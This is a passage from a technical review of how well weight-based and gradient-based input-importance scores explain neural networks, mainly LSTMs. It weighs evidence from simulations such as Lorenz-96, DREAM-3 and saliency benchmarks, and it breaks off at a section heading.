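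The result describes the worst case over all models in the class, so the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset, none of them recurrent. Integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on the images.

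Column norms are neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not cover them, but a simpler argument shows that they can also mislead. They depend only on the input matrix, which does not restrict the output weights $v$. In the linear two-unit example without memory, the output is independent of $x_1$ when $v = (1, -1)$ and strongly dependent on it when $v = (1, 1)$, although the columns are the same in both cases. In a network with one step, the weight version of integrated gradients gives the same scores as the original, so the theorem applies to it directly.

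Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient always succeeds in a small enough neighbourhood. Their proposition uses the same neighbourhood for every model in the class, which is too strong if the class includes all differentiable functions. For example, $0$ and $Kx^2$ both have gradient zero at $x = 0$. But for any fixed $\delta > 0$, a large enough $K$ makes $Kx^2$ change by any desired amount within $\delta$ of $0$, so the claim needs a limit on curvature.

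Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) also derive a limit of this kind in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the prediction. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative when both gradients and curvature are small. Shapley-based scores are uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative about shallow ones. They conclude that anyone who supplies an explanation should also disclose how smooth or simple the model is, or show that the explanation holds throughout a region.

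*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that failure on highly non-linear models is unsurprising, so it proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also shows that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed where attributions to separate inputs fail.

Another response is to query the model directly. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the input, Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random evaluations detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability at least

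$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n ,$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give a 92% chance for one input. For ten inputs changing together, the paper's figure is roughly 20,000 evaluations for over 90%, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The theorem concerns attributions at a single example, and combining many examples can restore a guarantee. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) first shows that an input's Shapley-based score can be zero on every example the data could contain, even though the model's output clearly varies with that input. This can happen because the calculation mixes values from different examples, and the model's behaviour on those unrealistic mixtures can cancel its behaviour on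 real data. But the score is zero on every combination of the inputs' individually possible values, including combinations that never occur in the data, if and only if the model does not depend on the input anywhere in that set of combinations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling every column of the data independently before computing and averaging the scores, and they prove that a small average then justifies discarding the input. This guarantee is stronger than the zero-column condition in one respect, because it holds even when weights cancel. But for a network that reads 365 days of weather, shuffling each daily value separately produces sequences in which the temperature jumps at random from one day to the next. A large score could therefore come entirely from the network's response to unrealistic weather.

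## Weight-based rankings tested on simulated data

In a simulation, the analyst writes the equation that produces the target and so knows which inputs drive it. A ranking that puts an irrelevant input above a true driver is wrong about the data, but it may still correctly describe which inputs the network relies on, because the network may have learned something other than the equation. Simulated data can therefore test a score only if the network has learned the true drivers, which a low prediction error does not guarantee.

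### Large scores on irrelevant inputs

Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, simulated a series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

$$x_t = 0.3\,x_{t-1} - 0.6\,x_{t-4} - 0.5\,x_{t-9} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. They trained feed-forward networks to predict $x_t$ and scored the inputs by Olden's connection weights. One network received only the three true lags. The other received the last 15 values, of which the table shows five.

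| Input | True coefficient | Score with 3 inputs, no hidden units | Score with 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{t-1}$ | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| $x_{t-4}$ | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| $x_{t-9}$ | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| $x_{t-12}$ | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| $x_{t-13}$ | 0 | not included | 3.530 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

In the larger network, the two highest scores belong to irrelevant lags, yet its error is slightly lower than the smaller network's. Kingston and colleagues conclude that it learned the wrong relationship and that prediction error alone cannot reveal this. However, they report that the two networks' outputs almost coincided when plotted. The smaller network does not receive $x_{t-12}$ or $x_{t-13}$, so these lags can hardly have moved the larger network's output four times as much as $x_{t-1}$ did. The other inputs could not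 have cancelled such an effect, because each lag contains its own noise. More likely, the scores overstate how much the larger network relied on these lags. For example, a hidden unit on the flat part of its activation function could have large weights on both lags and barely respond to either.

The scores in the smaller network are close to the true coefficients, but this is weak support for the method because that network has no hidden units, so its connection weights are regression coefficients.

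Kingston and colleagues found the three true lags with a randomisation test. They shuffled the targets, retrained the network many times and kept an input only if its connection weight exceeded 95% of the weights it received with shuffled targets. They repeated this with the remaining inputs, for seven rounds with ordinary backpropagation and four with a search algorithm designed to escape local minima. Both versions ended with the right inputs and no hidden units. The test discarded the two inputs that had the largest scores at the start, so the raw size of a connection weight was misleading.

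### Connection weights and Garson's method

*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (*Ecological Modelling*, 2003) compared eight importance methods on ecological field data. Nobody knew the true importance of the variables, so the comparison could show how the methods differed but not which was right. A year later, *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* replaced the field data with repeated simulations with known relationships.

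The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the connection weights method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the predictors correctly. The others identified the first few important variables or none. Garson's method did worst, although it was the most widely used in ecology at the time.

Cancellation between hidden units may explain why the two weight-based methods gave such different results. If the hidden units are close to linear, training determines an input's connection-weight score but not the separate products that Garson's method adds up. The random starting weights can leave an irrelevant input with large products of opposite sign, and plain gradient descent need not remove them once the predictions are right. Garson's method ignores their signs, so they don't cancel, and it can rank that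 input above one that drives the output.

Small feed-forward networks and simple relationships are favourable conditions for connection weights, because the hidden units can stay close to linear. A curved relationship can defeat the method even with one input. Many species do best at a middling temperature, and a network could represent such a response as

$$F(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1).$$

The output is 1.52 at $x = 0$ and 0.23 at $x = \pm 2$, so temperature has a large effect. But the two products are 1 and −1, so the connection-weight score is zero. Recurrent networks add another difficulty because the sum changes with the lag. The 0.92 is therefore good evidence against Garson's method, but little evidence of how connection weights would perform in an LSTM.

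### The variance-based score and random forests

The variance-based score combines how much an input's weights varied during training with their final size. De Sá tested it on several well-known classification and regression problems. The scores from both shallow and deep networks correlated highly with the importance scores of random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

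Variance-based scores can correlate strongly with a forest's scores but only weakly with the true importances. If the variance-based scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the forest's scores, and the forest's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true importances, the correlation between the variance-based scores and the true importances could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Even if the forest's scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the true importances, the lower limit would be only 0.62.

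A forest is also a different model and may use different inputs. If two rain gauges give identical readings, a forest can split on both while a network uses only gauge A. A score that correctly explained the network would then differ from the forest's importance scores. De Sá's comparison makes it plausible that the method picks up something about the data, but it doesn't show that the method explains a particular network.

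### Training an LSTM to have zero columns

Tank and colleagues provide the strongest case for using a recurrent network's weights to identify which inputs it relies on. They trained the network so that its weights would be informative, because they wanted to find Granger causality between time series. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the remaining series provide.

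They train a separate LSTM for each target series and add a penalty on the column norms to the squared prediction error,

$$\sum_t \big(x_{t,i} - F_i(x_{<t})\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2 ,$$

where $F_i$ is the network for series $i$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all earlier values of all the series. The penalty favours removing an input from the three gates and the cell update together.

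Each training step has two parts. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the prediction error, with step size $\gamma$. The second, the proximal step, shortens every input column by a fixed length:

$$W_{:j} \;\leftarrow\; \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\lambda}{\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2}\Big)_{\!+} W_{:j} ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.01$, a column of norm 0.5 shrinks to 0.49, and a column of norm 0.008 becomes exactly zero. Ordinary weight decay would multiply both columns by the same factor and never reach zero. A column at zero stays there unless the gradient of the prediction error with respect to it is longer than $\lambda$, so an input must reduce the error fast enough to be let back in.

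If the method sets a true driver's column to zero, the score still correctly reflects that the network ignores that series, but the network has missed a real dependence in the data. The penalty also does not determine how weight is divided between duplicate inputs. Two identical rain gauges affect the predictions only through the sum of their columns, and for a given sum, every split in which the columns point in the same direction gives the same minimum penalty.

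### Results on the Lorenz-96 system

The usual test is Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which $p$ variables form a ring:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (x_{i+1} - x_{i-2})\,x_{i-1} - x_i + F .$$

The constant $F$ drives the system, and higher values make it more chaotic. Each variable responds to itself and three neighbours, so 80 of the 400 possible links among the 20 variables are real.

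Researchers score the recovered links by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tank and colleagues compared their sparse LSTM with a feed-forward version of the same method and with two other ways of scoring an LSTM's inputs. One uses the attention weights that the network computes for its inputs. The other retrains the LSTM without each series in turn and records how much the error rises. The table gives mean AUROCs over five random starts for series of 250, 500 and 1,000 time steps.

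| Method | $F=10$, 250 steps | 500 | 1,000 | $F=40$, 250 steps | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feed-forward network | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.840 | 0.896 | 0.955 |
| Sparse LSTM | 0.813 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.751 | 0.878 | 0.944 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.637 | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.690 |
| LSTM retrained without each series | 0.479 | 0.494 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.511 |

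The sparse LSTM did much better than the other two LSTM methods in every column. On linear simulated series of 1,000 steps, it scored 0.976 and 0.978.

Tank and colleagues trained networks over a range of values of $\lambda$ and, at each value, counted a link as absent if its column was exactly zero. A link's rank therefore depends on how strong a penalty is needed to make its column zero, so these results do not test the column norms of a single network. Tank and colleagues did use the norms as link strengths between body parts when they applied the method to recordings of human movement, but nobody knows the true strengths in those recordings.

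Retraining scored no better than chance, which is surprising because Granger causality concerns whether withholding a series makes predictions worse. Tank and colleagues suggest that the LSTMs overfitted the short series and that the remaining series often retained the signal of the withheld one. Overfitting makes the comparison uneven, since the sparse LSTM had a penalty to limit it and the retrained LSTMs did not. The benchmark is also ambiguous, because a variable can appear in the equation and still be unnecessary for prediction if its neighbours carry the same information.

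### How dependable the sparse LSTM is

Other researchers have since run the sparse LSTM on their own Lorenz-96 simulations to compare it with new methods. *Economy Statistical Recurrent Units For Inferring Nonlinear Granger Causality* (2019) and Zhou, Bai and colleagues' *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (2024) reported results close to the original ones. Suryadi, Ong and Chew's *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data* (2022) reported a much lower AUROC for the more chaotic system. All results below are for 500 time steps.

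| Source | Variables | AUROC, $F=10$ | AUROC, $F=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank and colleagues | 20 | 0.934 | 0.878 |
| *Economy Statistical Recurrent Units For Inferring Nonlinear Granger Causality* | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Suryadi and colleagues | 20 | 0.986 | 0.656 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | 0.974 | 0.896 |

Suryadi and colleagues recorded the system every 0.1 time units instead of Tank and colleagues' 0.05, and left out the easy links from each variable to itself. These choices may account for part of the drop, but the sparse feed-forward network still scored 0.996 on the same data, so the links can be found. Suryadi and colleagues also gave each method the penalty strength that best recovered the true links, an advantage that someone with real data would not have.

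The recurrent version did worse on their linear data too, scoring 0.719 against 0.999 for the feed-forward version. Suryadi and colleagues think this is because many of the links existed only at longer lags. A feed-forward network receives each past value as a separate input, but an LSTM has one column for all lags and must learn to remember what it needs. Since reading weights worked very well in the feed-forward network on the same data, the problem seems to be what the LSTM learned from a few hundred time steps rather than the use of weights as such.

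The training objective is also degenerate unless the method normalises the weights, as Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022) point out in *Granger Causality using Neural Networks*. The penalty covers only the input columns, so a network can shrink them and enlarge later weights to compensate. With ReLU units this compensation is exact, so the penalty can become arbitrarily small without removing any input.

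In practice the method still finds zeros, but they can depend on how the network is trained. Tank and colleagues saw little variation between random starts, with 95% confidence intervals within one percentage point for the sparse LSTM on Lorenz-96. However, Covert, Tank and colleagues warn in *The Neural-GC*, the published code for the method, that training first without the penalty and then adding it can give a different result, which they attribute to the objective having more than one local minimum.

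Exact zeros are not essential for a good ranking. Horváth and colleagues add the penalty to the loss and use Adam, a common optimiser, which leaves small non-zero weights and so requires a threshold. They found the threshold easy to choose by inspecting the values. In a test by Tank and colleagues on feed-forward networks, Adam scored 0.983 and 0.951 for the two values of $F$, while proximal steps scored 0.980 and 0.941. Exact zeros do, however, guarantee that the network ignores the corresponding series.

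A user must still choose $\lambda$, since different values keep different inputs. Tank and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which picks the value whose network predicts best on held-out data. But that network may not have the right inputs. In Kingston and colleagues' experiment, the network with 12 irrelevant inputs had the slightly lower error.

### Penalising the derivatives instead

Zhou and colleagues object that a penalty on the first layer requires a separate network for every target and may keep the network from learning complex relationships. It also cannot distinguish between an LSTM's lags. They instead penalize the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. One network predicts all the series, and the loss is the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the size of the Jacobian. After training, they rank the links by the Jacobian's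 entries.

The magnitude of the full Jacobian is slow to compute because the matrix has one row for each output. When the penalty is the sum of squared entries, Zhou and colleagues estimate it from the derivative of a random combination of the outputs. Using one combination per training step gave nearly the same results as the exact calculation with a small fraction of the computation.

They mainly used feed-forward networks, but they also tried the penalty on an LSTM, using Lorenz-96 with $F = 40$. The AUROCs were:

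- 0.661 for an ordinary LSTM, read by its Jacobian
- 0.896 for the sparse LSTM, read by its input columns
- 0.942 for an LSTM trained with the Jacobian penalty, read by its Jacobian

Adding the penalty raised the Jacobian's score by 0.281, while the two penalised LSTMs differed by only 0.046, so the penalty mattered far more than the choice between weights and derivatives. The experiment did not score an unpenalised LSTM by its column norms, which would have directly tested the penalty's effect on weight-based scores. In a network that predicts ten series at once, those norms would give an input the same score for every target. The evidence for weights is indirect. The sparse LSTM's good results all come from networks that the penalty had pushed towards zero columns, and the connection weights in Kingston and colleagues' experiment matched the true coefficients only after pruning.

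The ordinary LSTM scored low, but its Jacobian may still have described it accurately, because the Jacobian contains the network's exact derivatives. If an overfitted network responds to irrelevant series, its derivatives will correctly show that. Zhou and colleagues found signs of overfitting in their feed-forward network. Without the penalty, the loss was 0.0047 on the training data and 0.1088 on the test data. With it, the losses were 0.0197 and 0.0830. The penalty changed what the network learned as well as how easily an analyst could read it.

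Other changes to the network can have the same benefit. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of residual layers, which add their output to their input, in feed-forward networks whose inputs they scored with the Jacobian. On Lorenz-96, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.875 with no residual layers and from 0.954 to 0.995 with one. With five, the AUROC was already 0.995 without the penalty and rose only to 0.999 with it. On simulated brain scans, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.764 to 0.898 with no residual layers but lowered it slightly, from 0.766 to 0.748, with five.

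Neither penalty helps explain a network that is already in use. Retraining the Ajichay runoff model with a sparsity penalty would produce a new model, whose zero columns would show which inputs it ignores. A water manager could use the new model instead if it predicts runoff equally well, but its zero columns would prove nothing about the old one.

### More realistic simulations

Lorenz-96 is an easy test in some ways. The recurrent network receives every variable in the system, and with 20 variables, a fifth of the possible links are real. DREAM-3, a set of five simulated gene networks, is harder. Each gene network has 100 genes, 46 short recordings of 21 time points, and unrecorded factors. Between 1.2% and 5.5% of the possible links are real.

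Tank and colleagues reported that the sparse LSTM beat the earlier methods they tested on all five networks. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, which took the sparse LSTM's results from earlier work, its AUROC ranged from 0.519 to 0.629. The Jacobian-penalised feed-forward network ranged from 0.560 to 0.678, and 0.678 was the highest score of any method on any network. Two other methods scored below 0.5 on at least one network. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small number of observations, which leads neural networks to overfit.

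Even the sparse LSTM's best score here, an AUROC of 0.629, would be of little practical use. In that simulated network, about 125 of roughly 10,000 possible links are real. At that score, an average real link ranks below about 3,700 absent ones. A biologist who tested links from the top of the list would mostly be testing links that don't exist.

Results on simulated brain scans were mixed. The sparse LSTM averaged 0.585 over five simulated subjects in Suryadi and colleagues' test, but scored 0.845 on the first of those subjects in Zhou and colleagues' test. Suryadi and colleagues' own method, a feed-forward network with a penalty on its input weights, ranks links by the average absolute derivative and scored 0.886 over the five subjects. The sparse feed-forward network, which ranks links by its weights, scored 0.605. Ranking by derivatives did much better on these data, whereas ranking by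 weights did slightly better on Lorenz-96 with $F = 40$ (0.996 to 0.970). The two methods also use different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the importance score.

More recent work suggests that a special penalty may not always be necessary. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a network on 1,000 steps of a 20-variable Lorenz-96 system with $F = 20$, using only weight decay and dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. It reports that the network still learned the true links. The evidence comes from two runs. The method finds the links by comparing distributions of prediction errors, so the results show that the network learned the links but not that its weights reveal them.

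None of these experiments ranked inputs by summed Fisher or Synaptic Intelligence scores. Their results for recurrent networks concern column norms under a sparsity penalty, so they cannot be applied to scores that measure sensitivity or movement during training.

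## Gradient-based rankings tested on sequences

Unlike the column norm, the gradient depends on the recurrent weights and the slopes of the activation functions. But in a recurrent network, the gradient for an early input is a product that includes a factor for every later step. This product can become negligible even when the input determines the prediction.

### How the gradient shrinks over time

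In the simple recurrent network, let $D_s$ be the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes at step $s$, with entries $1-h_{s,i}^2$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = v^\top D_T\,U\,D_{T-1}\,U \cdots D_{t+1}\,U\,D_t\,W .$$

Each extra step back in time multiplies the gradient by $U$ and another matrix of slopes. With a single unit, their product is one number, $u(1-h_s^2)$. After 50 steps, $0.95^{50} = 0.077$ of the gradient is left if that number is 0.95 at every step, and about 0.000014 is left if it is 0.8.

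An LSTM can slow this decay. Ignoring effects that pass through the gates and the cell update, the gradient travels back along the cell state:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_T) \odot \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s .$$

The decay now depends on the forget gates. Gates of 0.95 leave 0.077 after 50 steps, as before, but gates of 0.99 leave 0.61.

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) also traces the decay to the forget gate. Its approximation includes the factor $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$ at every step, but the direct path has it only once, at the end. With forget gates of 0.99, output gates of 0.5 and a cell state near zero, the approximation gives about $5\times10^{-16}$ after 50 steps, while the direct path gives 0.30. The derivation therefore exaggerates how fast an LSTM's gradients must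 vanish, and the evidence against using those gradients comes mainly from the experiments.

### Informative blocks placed early, in the middle and late

Ismail and colleagues generated two-class sequences with 100 variables and 100 steps. All values were noise with variance 1, but within one block they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block covered steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100. After training the networks, they computed each input value's *saliency*, the absolute gradient of the class output with respect to that value, and measured how much the saliency overlapped with the block. Their argument also covers simple recurrent networks, but they tested only types of LSTM.

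| Network | Early: overlap | Early: accuracy (%) | Middle: overlap | Middle: accuracy (%) | Late: overlap | Late: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 | 53.4 | 0.000 | 98.6 | 0.019 | 100.0 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 | 99.9 | 0.001 | 100.0 | 0.002 | 100.0 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 | 100.0 | 0.048 | 100.0 | 0.045 | 100.0 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 | 100.0 | 0.124 | 100.0 | 0.110 | 100.0 |

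The paper's overlap formula compares saliency with the size of every input value, including noise. For a block that covered every variable for 30 steps, a map of ones on the block and zeros elsewhere would therefore score only about 0.23, where 1 is perfect. The scores near 0.1 are thus better than they look.

The early block is weak evidence against saliency, because the plain LSTM classified those sequences little better than chance. If it had not learned to use the block, a saliency map that ignored it would be correct. The middle block is stronger evidence. The LSTM classified those sequences with 98.6% accuracy, so it must have used information from at least 30 steps before the end, yet its saliency did not overlap with the block at all.

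Even so, the network may have used only a small part of the block. The average of $n$ independent values from the block identifies the class with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Five values give 98.7% accuracy and ten give 99.9%. A single variable has 40 values in the middle block, so an accurate map could give low scores to most of the block.

The max-pooling results in the supplement to *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* support the same conclusion. Max pooling sends each unit's largest value over time directly to the output, so the gradient does not have to travel back from the last step. The overlap was still close to zero at every position, so vanishing gradients cannot be the whole reason. The gradient probably reached only the few steps at which the units peaked.

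### Sensitive to noise, reliant on the signal

A single linear unit reproduces much of the LSTM's pattern. Suppose it reads one variable with weight 1, keeps 95% of its value at each step and predicts the class from the sign of its final value. Its accuracy is then 55% for the early block, 88% for the middle block and almost 100% for the late one.

The gradient averages 0.09 over the middle block, which carries the signal, and 0.52 over the last 30 steps, which contain only noise, so it ranks the noise above the signal. This is exact as a measure of sensitivity, because changing a late value does move the output more. But the unit relies entirely on the middle block. Replacing that block lowers the accuracy to 50%, whereas replacing the last 30 steps with those of another sequence leaves it at 88%.

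### Vanished gradients and forgotten inputs

A vanishing gradient can also correctly reflect that an input has little effect. If a linear unit keeps 80% of its value at each step, an input from 50 steps ago has almost no effect on the output, so ranking it as important would be wrong. Calling saliency "biased" towards late steps assumes that the network still uses the early ones, which cannot be established from the design of the data.

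But gradients also vanish in networks that remember perfectly. Consider the unit

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t),$$

which receives 2 or −2 at the first step and zeros afterwards. It settles at 0.96 or −0.96, according to the sign of the first input, and stays there indefinitely. Near either value the slope of tanh is 0.083, so each step multiplies the gradient by 0.17. The table compares this unit with two linear ones, 50 steps after the first input.

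| Unit | Gradient for the first input | Change in output when that input goes from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, keeps 80% | 0.000014 | 0.00006 |
| Linear, keeps 95% | 0.077 | 0.31 |
| Tanh unit above | below $10^{-38}$ | 1.9 |

The tanh unit has by far the smallest gradient and the largest response. A small change to the first input has no lasting effect, but changing its sign reverses the output. Saturated gates cause the same mismatch between gradient and response within a single step.

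Integrated gradients should give the first input its full contribution of 0.96, measured from a baseline of zeros, but in practice the calculation fails. Nearly all of the change in output occurs while the input is less than a trillionth of its real size, so a calculation with 1,000 evenly spaced steps, the number Kratzert and colleagues used, usually misses the change and gives a score of almost zero. If one of the steps falls exactly on the baseline, the score is enormous instead. An analyst can detect either error by checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

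An analyst can distinguish forgetting from a misleading gradient by changing the early input and measuring the output. The analyst keeps the weights fixed and replaces the early part of a sequence with the corresponding part of another example, so that the new values are realistic. If neither the output nor the error changes over many such swaps, the network does not use the differences between those parts. If either changes while the gradient is close to zero, the gradient is misleading.

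The analyst should replace the whole stretch at once, because many small effects can add up. In the linear unit that keeps 95% of its state at each step, raising a single input from −1 to 1 changes the output 50 steps later by 0.15. Raising all 40 inputs in the middle block from −1 to 1 changes the output by 7.5, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise.

Ismail and colleagues ran a related test on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection. Each sequence had 38 time steps recorded while a person gambled or did a memory task, followed by 10 steps of rest, and the networks had to tell which task the person had done. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the top 10% of values by saliency for the LSTM came from the rest period, which makes up 21% of the sequence.

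Dropping the values that the LSTM's own gradients ranked high lowered its accuracy by 2%. Dropping the values that a second network, with input-cell attention, marked as salient lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM therefore relied more on values that its own gradients had ranked low, so forgetting those values cannot explain their low rank. The test set had only 183 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

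### What input-cell attention changes

Input-cell attention gives the gradient a shorter route. At step $t$ the network forms weighted averages of all the inputs so far, $X_t$, and passes them to the LSTM cell in place of the current input:

$$M_t = A_t X_t, \qquad A_t = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big).$$

Each row of $A_t$ holds one weight for every step up to $t$, and the weights in a row add up to 1. An early input can then reach the last cell without passing through the steps in between. When Ismail and colleagues added the attention only at the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in the plain LSTM but still faded.

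Like the Jacobian-penalised LSTM, the network with input-cell attention is a new network and does not explain an existing one. Better saliency also need not mean higher accuracy. When the block's position varied between sequences, this network had a higher overlap than the one with ordinary self-attention (0.104 against 0.060) but a lower accuracy (77.6% against 100%).

### Important times and important variables

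The same group's next benchmark removed one weakness of the first by reporting results only for networks with over 95% accuracy. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues generated 70 datasets by combining ten arrangements of the informative values with seven kinds of background series. Most datasets had 50 variables and 50 time steps. They trained two types of LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer, then scored the importance of the inputs using gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley-based scores and several methods that replace input values.

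The test of each ranking replaced the highest-scoring values with fresh draws from the distribution that generated the background, which avoids the unrealistic inputs that ordinary shuffling can create. For the plain LSTM, replacing the values a method ranked highest lowered accuracy no more clearly than replacing values at random.

Across the networks, the methods usually found the right time steps but not the right variables. When one variable at a step scored high, almost all the others at that step did too. This is a serious problem for ranking inputs, because summing these scores over time mixes informative variables with irrelevant ones.

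Ismail and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but the algebra suggests a partial explanation for recurrent networks. In a simple network with one unit, the gradient for variable $j$ at step $t$ is $\gamma_t w_j$, where $\gamma_t$ is the same for every variable. The variables therefore rank by $|w_j|$, the column norm, at every step, even if each matters at a different time. With more units, the order can change between steps, but it usually becomes stable for inputs far in the past. In the linear two-unit example, the gradient for $x_1$ is 0 at the latest step and approaches four times the gradient for $x_2$ as the lag grows. This explanation does not cover the convolutional network, which had the same problem.

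The benchmark also includes a correction, *temporal saliency rescaling*. It masks each time step in turn and records how much the whole saliency map changes. At the steps that matter most, it also masks the variables one at a time and multiplies each variable's score by the score for the time step. For the convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on a block in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 on a moving block. These gains are modest, and with 50 variables and 50 steps the method can require 2,550 saliency maps instead of one.

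The paper appeared at NeurIPS (2020), which published the reviews alongside it. One reviewer objected that most of the submitted datasets were images with one axis relabelled as time. The published version uses autoregressive and other time series as backgrounds, but most of the informative values still form rectangular blocks. Another reviewer noted that the paper does not explain why LSTMs are harder to interpret. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) later reported better saliency on this benchmark for the convolutional network and the LSTM with input-cell attention, again by training the networks differently.

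### Scoring an observation by the shift in the prediction

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method, FIT, is for models that update a prediction at every step, such as a patient's risk of death. It asks how much of the latest change in the prediction a new observation accounts for. If $p_{t-1}$ is the predicted distribution before the new data, $p_t$ the one after all of them and $p_{t,S}$ the one after only the observations in the set $S$, the score is

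$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t,S}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another.

Suppose new measurements raise a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 80%. The first term is then 0.83. If heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 70%, the second term is 0.03 and heart rate scores 0.81. If blood pressure alone would have raised it to 25%, blood pressure scores 0.17. To compute $p_{t,S}$, the method uses a second model to generate plausible values for the measurements outside $S$, given the past and the values in $S$, and averages the resulting predictions.

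Tonekaboni and colleagues tested it on simulated series with three variables. In the first set, the label changes when a particular variable spikes. In the other two sets, the variable that drives the outcome changes when a hidden state changes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Spike | Changing state | Switching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
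| Replacing an observation with a random draw from the data | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

Simple replacement did best on the easy task, and FIT did best on the two harder ones. But the harder tasks treat an observation as important only at the moment the state changes. Gradient methods often identified the right variable but marked it as important for as long as the state lasted, which is defensible because that variable drives the outcome throughout the state. The harder tasks favour FIT partly because they use the same definition of importance.

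The results on intensive-care records were mixed. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring observations per patient, carrying earlier values forward, and measured the fall in AUROC. For a recurrent network that predicted death within 48 hours, AUROC fell by 0.133 when FIT ranked the observations and by 0.056 when integrated gradients did. For a model that predicted treatments, integrated gradients did better, with a fall of 0.068 compared with 0.050 for FIT.

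FIT scores can also differ from the model's reliance on an input. FIT scores an observation by its effect on the prediction at the same step, so January snow that affects runoff only in April could score zero. And because the generated values depend on the observed ones, if the model uses one of two duplicate inputs and ignores the other, both get the same score.

### Relevance that grows backwards

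Scores can also explode. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) trained a linear recurrent network with 16 hidden units on sequences of 100 steps. The input was the same at every step except step 80, where one of two other values determined the class. The network was 100% accurate, but layer-wise relevance propagation without normalisation gave the early steps enormous scores. A version that kept the total relevance constant from step to step ranked step 80 highest.

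The explosion seems to come from the propagation rule that Xiong and colleagues chose for the demonstration. The rule divides a unit's relevance among its positive contributions and then multiplies by 1.5. Relevance reaching the first step has therefore been multiplied by 1.5 about 80 more times than relevance reaching step 80, which makes it larger by a factor of $1.5^{80}$, or about $10^{14}$. The usual form of the rule also subtracts half the relevance through the negative contributions, which restores the total, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that most common rules are already roughly normalised. The experiment is a good reason to check that total relevance is preserved, but it does not show that standard relevance propagation generally explodes in recurrent networks.

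Xiong and colleagues expect the prediction to depend only on step 80. They are right about which input the network relies on, since no other input ever varies. But a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so putting one of the two informative values at step 90 would almost certainly change the output too.

### Randomising the weights

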